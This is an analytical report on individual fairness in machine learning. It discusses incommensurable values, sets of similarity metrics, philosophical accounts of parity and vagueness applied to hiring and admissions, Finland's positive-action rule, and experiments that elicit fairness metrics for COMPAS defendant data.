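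E_p(u) is the average utility of the prizes in p, weighted by their probabilities. Two functions are enough for Adele.

| | Charity | Professor | Professor + $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 10 | 8 | 8.01 |
| Second utility function | 8 | 10 | 10.01 |

Both functions rank the professorship higher with the bonus than without it. They rank the charity differently, so Adele has no preference between it and either version of the professorship.

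Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists whenever preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness, and the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. Manolo states the two main axioms. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them. Continuity means that if a person finds each lottery in one sequence at least as good as the matching lottery in another, the same holds for the lotteries the sequences approach.

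Allowing incomplete preferences has a drawback, which Fleisher mentions and an example by Caspar Hare illustrates. In a version of the example with the two applicants, the university tosses a coin for its last place. Under one plan, it admits Claire on heads and Bridget on tails, and gives the winner a $20 book token. Under the other plan, it admits Bridget on heads and Claire on tails, and gives no token. The first plan seems better, since it gives each applicant the same chance as the other plan and adds a token. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the committee will not prefer the result of the first plan. If it lands heads, for example, the committee has to compare admitting Claire with a token to admitting Bridget without one, and the token is too small to settle that.

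The first plan does better under a set of utilities. Suppose one function assigns 10 to admitting Bridget and 8 to admitting Claire, the other assigns 8 to Bridget and 10 to Claire, and a token adds 0.1 to either. On both functions, the first plan averages 9.1 and the second averages 9. Hare also favours the first plan. Anyone who says that the committee must choose it has to reject a principle that the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls Link. According to Link, if you are rationally certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose one over the other. Fleisher regards this as a significant difficulty for theories that allow for incommensurable values.

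### One metric for each permissible weighting

A university could similarly use a set of metrics, one for each permissible way of weighing its values. The idea that more than one way can be permissible has support in philosophy. Chang discusses the possibility that no single way of weighing originality, insight and clarity correctly measures philosophical talent. The extension of this idea to individual fairness and the tests that follow are this report's own analysis.

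Suppose the three choices of v and w in the earlier table are the permissible ones, and one applicant counts as closer to Alice than another only if all three metrics agree. Claire is closer with 1320 than with 1300 on every metric, but the metrics disagree about whether she or Bridget is closer at either score. No single metric could represent these judgements together. If Claire gained 70 points instead of 20, she would be closer than Bridget on all three metrics.

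Replacing each distance with a range would not work. Alice is 0.42 to 0.48 from Claire and 0.40 to 0.46 from Claire with a score of 1320. These ranges overlap, so they do not show that the higher score brings Claire closer to Alice, although it does on every metric. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that ranges of value cannot represent options that are on a par.

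The university must also decide what it means to satisfy a set of metrics. On a strict reading, a rule must meet the Lipschitz condition for every metric in the set. On a lenient reading, it must meet the condition for at least one. Suppose again that Alice is certain of a place and that Claire has her original score of 1300.

| Bridget's chance | Claire's chance | Metrics satisfied | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
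|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | all three | passes | passes |
| 58% | 52% | only v = 60, w = 40 | fails | passes |
| 52% | 52% | none | fails | fails |

The rule that gives Bridget and Claire 52% each shows why the lenient reading should be applied to the whole rule and not to each pair of applicants. The 48-point gap between Alice and Bridget is acceptable when v is 40 and w is 60, and the same gap between Alice and Claire is acceptable when v is 60 and w is 40. An auditor who checked each pair separately would therefore find a metric that permits each gap. But the university would be judging Bridget and Claire each by the weights that are worst for her, and no single set of weights would justify both decisions.

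The strict reading can be more restrictive than any one of its metrics. All three put Bridget and Claire 0.30 apart, so each alone would let their chances differ by up to 30 percentage points. But suppose Dana, who has a 1300 and has neither volunteered nor won anything, also applies. Bridget's chance can differ from Dana's by at most 12 points when v is 40, and Claire's can differ from Dana's by at most 12 points when w is 40. Bridget's and Claire's chances can therefore differ by at most 24 points. With enough applicants in between, enforcing all three metrics amounts to enforcing one that counts both a year of volunteering and a win as 40 points.

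The same effect led from two exact SAT metrics to the constant rule, but it is much milder here because each metric gives some weight to every difference. If one permissible metric gave volunteering no weight, all applicants who differed only in volunteering would need the same chance.

The strict reading therefore leads back to a single function, which contradicts the committee by putting Claire, with 1320, closer to Alice than Bridget is. Following that function still guarantees that no permissible metric is breached. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) similarly notes that a learned "submetric", whose distances exceed the true ones by at most a small error, can reverse the order in which people judge others to be similar without technically violating individual fairness. Fleisher's derivation rules out an accurate metric but not a cautious one. The drawback of a cautious metric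 is that the university may have to treat people more alike than it should, and the paper on submetrics warns that treating dissimilar people differently may often be just as important as treating similar people alike.

A university that prefers the lenient reading can pick one permissible metric, publish it and follow it. This resembles using Aumann's single utility function. The university acts on a complete set of comparisons, which goes beyond its own judgements but doesn't contradict any comparison on which all the permissible metrics agree. It could tell Bridget in advance how it would treat her, though it could not claim that its metric was the only correct one.

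The theorem about sets of utilities does not guarantee that a suitable set of metrics exists, and it could not determine the metrics' scale. The scale matters because rescaling a metric changes how differently people may be treated, whereas rescaling a utility function changes no preferences. Even a complete record of who the committee considers more similar to whom would not determine the scale.

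Second, someone has to decide which metrics are permissible. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people understand it differently in different contexts, and adds that it is hard to measure even when they agree on what it means. A set of metrics that reflected both problems would have to vary the features as well as their weights. Each added metric can only tighten the requirement under the strict reading, perhaps until only the constant rule satisfies it, and can only loosen it under the lenient reading, until almost any rule passes. The people who choose the set would still have to defend its limits, for example by explaining why a year of volunteering may count for 40 SAT points but not for 10.

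### Why group criteria escape

Fleisher doubts one reply open to defenders of individual fairness, that incommensurable values are just as much of a problem for group criteria. A group criterion compares statistics, such as error rates for black and white defendants, and does not require anyone to measure how similar two people are. The model under test may use a metric internally, but that metric need not reflect moral values. The auditor only has to assign people to groups correctly. Fleisher grants that this is hard too, since groups such as races are socially constructed and people belong to several groups at once, but he considers it a different problem.

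This holds fully for statistical parity but, in this report's own analysis, only partly for other group criteria. Equal error rates and calibration depend on an outcome. The university can look up whether a student graduated, but if the outcome is being a good member of the university, someone has to decide how much Bridget's work for the community counts relative to Claire's research. Bridget might be a success under one weighting and a failure under another. Whether admitting her was a correct decision or a false positive would then depend on the weighting, and so her group's error rate would partly depend on it too.

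Statistical parity avoids the problem because it does not require comparing Bridget with Claire. If they belong to the same group and there is one place left, the same share of the group gets in whichever of them the university admits.

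## Hiring an ethicist from two different professions

Fleisher leaves open why Bridget and Claire are hard to compare, but the answer affects what an algorithm should output, including whether it should rank everyone. Sahlgren and Laitinen compare three explanations using the example of a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist.

A company hiring an ethicist uses a machine-learning system to score candidates for "hiring-worthiness", the covering value here. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers with well-cited publications on the ethics of technology. Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethical development at top companies. Alex gets 0.90 and Bill 0.89, perhaps because Alex has one more publication. Connie gets 0.88. The recruiters wonder whether any system could determine, even in principle, how Alex compares with Connie.

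Ranking Alex above Bill seems justified. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. If Alex differs from Bill only in having one more publication, Alex is the better candidate, provided that one more publication makes a record better. But *Comparative vagueness* (2026) argues that comparisons can be vague about how much of a property makes a difference, so it may be vague whether 41 publications are a better record than 40. The principle does not rank Alex against Connie, since each is better in some respects.

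### What the system should output

If Regan is right that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, a full ranking of the three candidates can be correct even if the recruiters cannot tell how Alex compares with Connie. A correct ranking requires a clear mathematical definition of hiring-worthiness and a model that tracks it well.

This doesn't make any particular ranking correct. If one vendor's system gives more weight to publications and ranks Alex first, while another gives more weight to industry experience and ranks Connie first, at least one ranking is wrong, but the recruiters can't use Regan's view to work out which. Sahlgren and Laitinen worry that such scores have only "quasi-precision", because hiring-worthiness may not be exactly measurable.

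Ruth Chang's alternative is that Alex and Connie are on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and there is no obvious way in which either was more creative overall. The small-improvement argument suggests that they were not equally creative either. To show that such pairs are still comparable, Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument. Here it is for the ethicist's job, with invented figures:

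1. Don is a philosopher with 4 publications and 2 years' experience. Connie is clearly better than Don, so the two are comparable.
2. Alex has 20 publications and 10 years' experience. One can get from Don to Alex in 24 steps, each adding one publication or one year.
3. A small change in one respect cannot make two very different candidates incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. Therefore Connie and Alex are comparable.

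The third line resembles the premise of a sorites paradox, such as the claim that losing one hair never makes a man bald, even though a man who loses every hair is bald. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang had denied that this phrase is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. Even if the phrase is precise, someone who believes that Alex and Connie are incomparable can insist that one of the 24 steps makes the difference between comparability and incomparability. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion.

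If Chang is right, the system should output a partial order that places Alex above Bill but does not rank Connie above or below either. It should also label Connie as on a par with both, because a missing ranking could instead mean that the candidates are incomparable. The distinction matters to defenders of parity because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a positive relation between two options makes a rational decision between them possible.

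Letting candidates who are on a par share a rank, as Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest, does not always work. Suppose Alex is on a par with Connie and would still be after publishing another paper. Connie would have to share a rank with both versions of Alex, but the improved version belongs above the original. The system would instead have to report how each pair of candidates compares.

Nien-hê Hsieh holds that some values are "clumpy", like grades. An essay with a slight flaw can deserve the same top grade as a perfect one, and he considers the two exactly equal in excellence when it does. On this view, if Alex, Bill and Connie are all top-notch candidates, they are equally worthy of being hired, even though Alex has an extra publication. The number of grades depends on how finely one needs to compare. Recruiters might begin with "top-notch" and "unsuitable" and later add "moderately suitable".

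On this account the system can still calculate scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, but the recruiters should treat everyone in the same grade as equal. A list of the five highest scorers would mislead them if seven candidates were top-notch. The grades also need boundaries, and if the top grade starts at 0.85, candidates with 0.851 and 0.849 get different grades, while those with 0.851 and 0.99 get the same one. Sahlgren and Laitinen say the boundaries should follow correct judgements of value, but they do not explain how to find them.

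John Broome and Luke Elson explain hard comparisons by vagueness. On their view, one of the three usual relations holds between Alex and Connie, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even after counting his hairs. To represent this, a system could produce one ranking for each acceptable way of making "hiring-worthy" precise. Alex would be above Bill in all of them, while Connie might be first in some, second in others and last in the rest.

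| Account | Alex and Connie | Output | Similarity metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparability (Regan) | One is better or they are equal, but we may not know which | Full ranking | Not ruled out, but a ranking does not supply the distances |
| On a par (Chang) | Comparable, but neither better nor equal | Alex above Bill, Connie on a par with both | None fits all the judgements |
| Clumpy value (Hsieh) | Equal if in the same grade | Grades | Possible, with distance zero within a grade |
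| Vagueness (Broome, Elson) | Better, worse or equal, but indeterminate which | Alex above Bill, Connie's place indeterminate | One for each precise meaning |

The last column bears on Fleisher's derivation, which makes three assumptions: Claire is exactly as far from the ideal student as Bridget before Claire gains 20 SAT points, she is still exactly as far afterward, and the points bring her closer to the ideal. If merit is clumpy and the 20 points leave Claire in the same grade, the third assumption is false. If Regan is right, at least one of the first two is false. On the vagueness account, at least one of the three is false on each precise meaning, though not always the same one. All three constrain the metric only if the applicants are on a par or incomparable, so Fleisher does need to take a side, at least for this part of his argument. Even if values are clumpy, someone still has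 to decide how far apart the grades are.

### Whether everything is comparable

Broome tried to prove that vagueness leaves no room for a fourth relation or for incomparability. Imagine philosophers lined up from worst to best, with Connie clearly better than the worst and clearly worse than the best. Suppose that when Connie is compared with any philosopher in the middle, neither is better and the two are not equal. This middle zone should have vague edges. Near the lower edge, it is false that the philosopher is better than Connie and indeterminate whether Connie is better than the philosopher.

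Under Broome's "collapsing principle", if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. This excludes the combination. The zone would therefore need sharp edges, so Broome concludes that it does not exist.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) accept Broome's conclusion but give a counterexample to his principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and the statue might count as heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze plus the crown is heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to contain only some of the crown, which is false.

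Dorr and colleagues base their own case on ordinary reasoning. The inference "Connie isn't as good a candidate as Alex, so Alex is a better candidate" sounds valid. If the two could be on a par or incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation of why such inferences seem valid is that, if two things can be assessed for some quality, one of them has at least as much of it as the other.

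Dorr and colleagues also appeal to the principle that a good candidate is better than one who isn't good. Suppose Paula, a philosopher, is just short of being a good candidate, and one more publication would make her one. If Connie is good, she is better than Paula without the publication, and if Connie isn't good, Paula with the publication is better than her. Connie therefore can't be on a par with both versions of Paula. But if she can be on a par with two versions of Alex, it is hard to see why the same should never be true of two versions of a candidate on either side of the line between good and not good. The same problem arises for "very good" and "extremely good". They consider it ad hoc to say that hard comparisons occur everywhere except across these lines.

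They attribute the appeal of the small-improvement argument to vagueness. People say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald, meaning that he is not definitely either. Similarly, someone who says "neither candidate is better, and they aren't equal" may mean only that none of these relations definitely holds.

Dorr and colleagues also imagine the chair of a hiring committee saying that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee will have to read their writing samples. It would be pedantic to object that assisting with one more course would have given one of them the better CV. Dorr and colleagues suggest that the chair is sorting CVs into coarse chunks, and that mentioning the extra course prompts a finer comparison. These chunks resemble Hsieh's grades, but they depend on how people are speaking, not on the value itself.

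Chang rejects the comparison with baldness because she thinks one may settle a borderline case arbitrarily, whereas people who disagree about a hard comparison have a real disagreement that an arbitrary choice would not resolve. Dorr and colleagues reply that judgements about hard comparisons can generate a sorites paradox too. Two series of careers that get steadily better, such as careers in law and in music, can be alternated so that each career is hard to compare with the next. For each neighbouring pair, people will deny that exactly one is good. Together, these denials imply that the best career is good only if the worst is. Vagueness must be involved somewhere, though the denials feel no different from the judgements that Chang wants to treat separately.

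Another reply, from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, is that philosophers can define a useful relation that allows for gaps even if the English word "better" does not. Dorr and colleagues don't object to new terms but answer that the original questions people ask using the ordinary word remain unsolved. Hájek and Rabinowicz's reply seems stronger for software, because a company can define what its system reports, and how English comparatives work does not determine which definition would be most useful to recruiters.

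*Comparative vagueness* raises a different difficulty, because Dorr and colleagues assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, and the small-improvement argument depends on the same assumption. The paper proposes an account based on semiorders, which rank one thing above another only if the difference between them exceeds a threshold. Semiorders avoid some transitive inferences that lead to paradox, and they reproduce the small-improvement pattern with ordinary scores. With a threshold of 0.015, a candidate who scores 0.90 ranks above one who scores 0.88, but neither ranks above or below one who scores 0.89.

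It does so only for small improvements. Suppose Alex could score 0.88, 0.90 or 0.92, depending on the number of publications. No score for Connie is within 0.015 of all three. A semiorder therefore cannot represent a case in which Connie would remain hard to compare with Alex after two improvements that each exceed the threshold.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against incomparability without relying on how people use comparatives. Suppose two graduates, Gita and Henry, could each get a research job or an industry job, and neither job is better for either of them. Under one plan, both get research jobs if a coin lands heads and industry jobs if it lands tails. Under another, Gita gets the research job and Henry the industry job on heads, they swap on tails, and each receives an extra $20.

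The plan with the money gives each graduate the same chance of each job and $20 more, so it seems better. Yet none of its possible results seems better than any result of the other plan. Whichever two results are compared, one graduate has the same job with $20 more, but the other has a different job, and $20 is too little to make that job seem better. One must therefore give up either the principle that a plan is better if it improves everyone's prospects, or the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some result of the first is better than some result of the second. Tarsney and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict under background assumptions they consider plausible. The example needs only two jobs such that adding a small bonus to either doesn't make it better than the other, so it is also a problem for the view that such jobs are on a par.

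### Finland's rule on roughly equal qualifications

Recruiters in Finland face a practical version of this question. Under the country's Non-Discrimination Act, as Sahlgren and Laitinen report it, employers must initially treat all candidates equally, but may select someone from an under-represented group from among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". This is a form of positive action, also called affirmative action. Sahlgren and Laitinen give three conditions that a hiring decision must meet to count as positive action, whether or not it is justified:

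- **Formally equal assessment:** the employer uses one model, with the same criteria and the same cut-off for everyone.
- **Absolute sufficiency:** the chosen candidate is good enough for the job, regardless of who else applied.
- **Imprecise equality:** the chosen candidate is roughly as well qualified as the one the employer passes over.

They argue that three standard methods for correcting bias in machine learning do not meet all these conditions. Suppose Connie belongs to an under-represented group, Alex and Bill do not, and the cut-off is 0.85.

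The employer could lower the cut-off to 0.80 for Connie's group. This violates formally equal assessment, because the groups would then have to meet different standards. Sahlgren and Laitinen add that it weights the candidates' qualifications differently. This second claim seems mistaken, since everyone's score stays the same, but the different cut-offs are enough to violate the condition.

Using a separate model for each group violates the same condition, because each model has its own standard of hiring-worthiness. Sahlgren and Laitinen leave open whether the scores from two such models could still share a common measure.

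The remaining method keeps one model and one cut-off, but changes rejections to acceptances for members of the under-represented group who score just below the cut-off. If Connie had scored 0.84, the system would accept both her and Alex, although there is only one job. With her actual score of 0.88, the method changes nothing, because she and Alex both pass already. The method doesn't give Connie priority over Alex in either case, because it lacks the comparative rule that Sahlgren and Laitinen consider essential to positive action: if two candidates are within some range R of each other, choose the one from the under-represented group.

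This rule is easy to program. With R set at 0.02, Connie gets the job ahead of Alex. But the rule always selects the same person as adding 0.02 to the score of everyone in her group and letting the group win ties. In both cases Connie beats Alex exactly when

Alex's score ≤ Connie's score + R

If qualifications lie on a single scale, "roughly the same" amounts to a small bonus, like the points a college might add to SAT scores. Formally equal assessment then restricts how the employer decides, but it still allows the result that a bonus would produce.

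If Regan is right and the scores are accurate, choosing Connie means hiring someone slightly less qualified. Any cutoff for what counts as "roughly" equal is then rather arbitrary, and the employer needs another reason, such as equity, to justify the choice.

On Hsieh's account, candidates in the same grade are exactly equal, so an employer who chooses between them does not hire a worse candidate. Choosing within a grade is no longer the same as giving a candidate a bonus. If the top grade starts at 0.85, Connie could win with 0.86 against a rival with 0.95, but not with 0.849 against one with 0.851. Sahlgren and Laitinen ask whether the law might also allow the employer to choose someone from the next grade down.

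If "roughly the same" means on a par, the employer again avoids hiring a worse candidate, and a commitment to equality can be the reason for choosing Connie. But suppose Bill belongs to an under-represented group. He is nearly identical to Alex but has one publication fewer, so he is slightly worse than Alex rather than on a par. On this reading, the employer could prefer Connie to Alex but could not prefer Bill to Alex, even though Bill's qualifications are much closer to Alex's. "On a par" therefore seems a poor reading of the Finnish rule, because the rule is about qualifications that are nearly the same, and candidates can be on a par because their qualifications are so different.

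### Commitment and politics in choosing a criterion

Fairness criteria can be as hard to compare as job candidates. Bryce Goodman argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that some of them are on a par with respect to fairness. He draws on Chang's view that when the facts give no decisive reason to choose one option, people can create a reason by committing to it. For example, someone torn between careers in philosophy and software development can commit to philosophy, and that commitment counts in favour of it. Goodman says that for fairness criteria, "nothing in the world will tell us the correct answer", so we must commit.

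Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treat the choice as political, because an AI system affects many people who judge it by different standards. This view seems to fit fairness criteria better than the career example does. A person choosing a career mostly commits herself, whereas a developer who commits to calibration for a court's risk score also decides how the court will treat defendants. Sahlgren and Laitinen think the two proposals are compatible, since a group can make a commitment together.

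However, they object to treating every trade-off between criteria as a choice of this kind. Suppose a town votes for the criterion that most benefits the people who are worst off. If the criteria were on a par, the vote would give the town its reason to choose that one. But one could also hold that fairness requires giving priority to the worst off, so the criterion was already the right choice before the vote and voting against it would have been a mistake.

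They suggest instead that the criteria may be comparable as parts of overall fairness. They liken the criteria to applicants for the job of best conception of fairness, and say we should test and compare them instead of just committing to one. A society that cannot yet satisfy several criteria together could settle for the second-best option for now. Sahlgren later developed this idea in the proposal about base rates that Erman and colleagues discuss.

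This reply shows less than Sahlgren and Laitinen claim. They write that the criteria may be "commensurate" with respect to fairness, but they define incommensurability as the lack of a common measure, and two things can share a covering value without having a common measure. Alex and Connie share the covering value of hiring-worthiness and are still hard to compare. Goodman can also accept that the criteria are all parts of overall fairness, because on Chang's account two things can be on a par only with respect to some covering value.

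Suppose Amsterdam's officials could not decide between equalising wrongful investigations and equalising false discovery rates, and still could not after learning that the first would spare one more person a needless investigation. Goodman could take this as a sign that the options are on a par and advise the officials to commit to one. On Regan's view, one option may still be fairer, so they would have a reason to keep trying to find out which.

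## Asking people which defendants are similar

People who can't write down a similarity metric may still recognise unfair treatment. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a metric from people's judgements, or at least a list of people whom a model should treat alike. Several experiments use ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, the data behind the dispute over COMPAS's error rates.

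### Two early experiments

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants. The students saw each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal record and current charge, and said whether the two should get the same prediction. They received no guidance about fairness, so a student who thought the police watched minorities too closely could give a black defendant's record less weight.

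Jung and colleagues turned the students' answers into 1,432 constraints without trying to learn a metric. They then searched for the most accurate model whose predicted chances of reoffending differed by no more than a set limit within each chosen pair. With no constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the defendants. For some students, a model could be much fairer by their own standards with only slightly more error. For others, no model did better than a mix of the best model and random guesses, and the worst error was 50%. Even among students with about 16 constraints each, the error varied by nearly 8 percentage points at an intermediate limit.

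The 50% error rate is higher than it needs to be. Since 46% of the defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would satisfy every constraint and be wrong only 46% of the time. The difference may be due to the search's use of a shortcut that does not guarantee the best model.

The experiment also shows little about how far the students agreed. The 5,829 records make about 17 million pairs, so two students can rarely have judged the same pair, and some of the variation between students may come from the pairs they drew. Jung and colleagues warn against using the results to change COMPAS, because the students were not among the people it affects. They suggest asking prison inmates.

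Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, did learn a metric, but without asking anyone about similarity. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each rated the same 200 defendants from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether they should get bail. Wang and colleagues then looked for a metric that put defendants with similar ratings close together. They used Mahalanobis metrics, which have the form

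d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)]

Here x − y lists the differences between two defendants' features, and the matrix M weights them. In the simplest case, M has one weight for each feature, and the weights determine how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another.

Wang and colleagues learned M from 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60. The learned metrics were much better than an unweighted distance at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves.

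The metric Wang and colleagues learned is really one of perceived risk. Participants earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do, so they had a reason to predict reoffending but not to think about fairness. A judge may want to treat two defendants differently even if they pose the same risk. The participants disagreed widely about how to treat defendants. Of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76.5%, while others would have granted it to none. Wang and colleagues did not train a fair model with their metric, so they did not measure how doing so would affect accuracy.

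### Asking about similarity and about gaps

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) asked ten annotators whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly. They judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Agreement was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.55 for the black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. If the annotators said yes half the time, two of them agreed, on average, on slightly more than three-quarters of the pairs.

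For each group of defendants, Shah fitted a separate Mahalanobis metric to the majority's answers. The metrics do not compare defendants across groups, so a model could give every black defendant a score of 1 and every white defendant a score of 0 and still comply with them.

Another 60 people judged how large a gap between two similar defendants' risk scores was acceptable. Thirty black participants judged pairs of black defendants, and 30 white participants judged pairs of white defendants. The median participant was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of about 0.04 in the black panel and 0.06 in the white panel, but the evidence for a real difference between the panels was weak. Participants within each panel differed more. By a stricter measure, the limits for the middle half of the white panel ranged from about 0.04 to 0.18.

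Shah then trained models to keep scores within the median limits. A model trained to a looser limit of 0.1 had scored 22% of similar pairs too far apart, with 68.1% accuracy. Training to the median limits reduced these figures to 3% and 67.2%. The drop in accuracy doesn't exactly measure the effect of enforcing the annotators' own standard, because the training data replaced sex and charge severity with two COMPAS scores, so the distances no longer meant what they had in the survey.

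Accuracy is also a poor measure of what is lost by removing the violations. Shah removed them without reducing accuracy by shrinking every score towards 0.5 until the gaps between scores were a tenth of their original size. Everyone stayed on the same side of 0.5 and so kept the same label, but the scores became much less informative about each person's risk. Räz warned about order-preserving contractions like this one.

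People may also accept different treatment of defendants whom a metric rates as similar. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 people 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland. A similarity function rated the defendants in each pair as highly similar, but a model had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. In one pair, both had 15 previous arrests and a violent non-felony charge, but one had one previous conviction and the other had two. Participants called the different labels fair 54% to 58% of the time, depending on whether they also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

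Nguyen and colleagues treat each such answer as evidence against the similarity function. But a participant could agree that the two defendants are very similar and still accept different labels, because any cut-off has to fall somewhere. That answer would be evidence against the Lipschitz condition for yes-or-no decisions, not against the similarity function.

### Ilvento's arbiter

Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* sets out a fuller procedure for building a metric. It relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task well and answers questions without having to explain the answers. The arbiter mostly makes comparisons, such as whether Ray is more like Sam or Tess, and occasionally gives a number, such as how far apart Ray and Sam are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento expects people to find it much harder to give numbers consistently, so the procedure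 uses as few as possible.

1. Choose a reference person, say Ray.
2. Ask comparisons until everyone is in order of distance from Ray. For 1,000 people this takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.
3. Ask for Ray's distance from the nearest and the farthest person on the list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone on the list the smaller distance.
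4. Estimate the distance between any two people from their distances to Ray, r:

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

By the triangle inequality, this estimate can exceed the true distance only by a small rounding error. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for the estimates therefore satisfies it for the true metric, within that error.

The estimates can be much too small, though. If Sam and Tess are both 0.3 from Ray, the estimated distance between them is zero, although the true distance could be as large as 0.6. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. If Sam is 0.1 from a second reference person, Uma, and Tess is 0.5 from her, the estimate rises to 0.4.

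The basic procedure assumes either a single arbiter or several who always agree. A more realistic version lets arbiters give slightly wrong distances and answer some comparisons with "too close to call". When arbiters give slightly different distances, Ilvento suggests using the smallest.

If the arbiters disagree strongly, she wants them to discuss the case, perhaps with outsiders. They may disagree because they have different expertise, because society has no agreed view of similarity for the task, or because of a mistake, a biased presentation of the data or another serious failure. Where society has no agreed view, she thinks a fair procedure may be a better aim than fairness defined by outcomes. She would worry about a system whose arbiters never disagreed. She hopes that people will find it easier to settle disputes about particular cases than about general principles.

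### How many auditors must object

In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) replace discussion with a voting rule. Each auditor on a panel reports a breach when the difference in two people's treatment exceeds the auditor's own measure of how different the people are, plus a small margin. The panel finds a breach if at least a share γ of its members report one.

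Suppose one defendant has a 70% chance of release and another has a 40% chance. Five auditors would allow these chances to differ by at most 10, 15, 25, 35 and 50 percentage points, and the margin is zero. The gap is 30 points, so the first three auditors object.

| Share required (γ) | Objections needed | Objections made | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 3 | breach |
| 60% | 3 | 3 | breach |
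| 80% | 4 | 3 | no breach |
| 100% | 5 | 3 | no breach |

At 20% any one auditor can veto the model, and at 100% any one auditor can excuse it. A court could compare these settings without asking the auditors more questions.

The panel's verdicts may not fit any metric even if each auditor's own judgements do. Suppose three auditors decide by majority about defendants X, Y and Z. The first thinks X and Y are identical and would allow Z's chances to differ from theirs by 40 points. The second thinks Y and Z are identical and would allow X's chances to differ from theirs by the same amount. The third thinks all three defendants are identical. A majority then requires equal chances for X and Y, and for Y and Z, but a majority would let the chances of X and Z differ by 40 points, which breaks the triangle inequality.

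### Learning a metric from comparisons alone

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, from May 2026, dispenses with numerical questions and allows for mistakes. Experts answer only questions of the form "is i more similar to j or to k?" The model assumes that the chance of the answer j is

P(j) = exp(d²(i, k)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

If the squared distances from i are 1 to j and 2 to k, an expert picks j 73% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to pick either one. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the metric and adjusts it step by step to make the observed answers more probable.

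This model assumes that every expert's answers come from the same Mahalanobis metric, plus random error. It does not fit an expert who weighs age differently from the others, or one who has no fixed weights.

The experiments did not test that assumption, because no real people answered the questions. For each dataset, the researchers generated a metric at random and simulated answers from it. The algorithm recovered the metric from these answers, and models trained to be fair by the recovered metric were almost exactly as fair by the original one. With the artificial data, recovering the metric took roughly 840,000 simulated answers about 120 people.

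The results therefore show that the algorithm can find such a metric if one exists. They are not evidence that people's judgements contain one, because the algorithm would return a matrix for any set of answers. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that a complete set of true similarities exists and that only some of them are visible, and they train a model to fill in the rest.

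Real answers could contradict the May 2026 model, however. Suppose experts split evenly over whether Ray is more like Sam, who has an old conviction for assault, or Tess, who has several recent ones for theft. The researchers then remove one theft from Tess's record, and 90% of the experts say that the new record is more like Ray's than the old one. According to the formula, the squared distance between Ray and Tess has fallen by ln 9, or about 2.2, so 90% of the experts should also say that Ray is more like Tess than Sam. If they still split evenly, the model is wrong, by the same reasoning as in the small-improvement argument.

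### Bias that everyone shares

Fleisher objects that a metric learned from people will contain their biases, and that asking more people will not remove the biases they share. If ten arbiters each misjudge the distance between two defendants by 5 points in random directions, averaging their answers cancels most of the error. But if all ten add 5 points because one defendant is black and the other is white, the average will be 5 points too high, no matter how many more arbiters with the same bias are asked.

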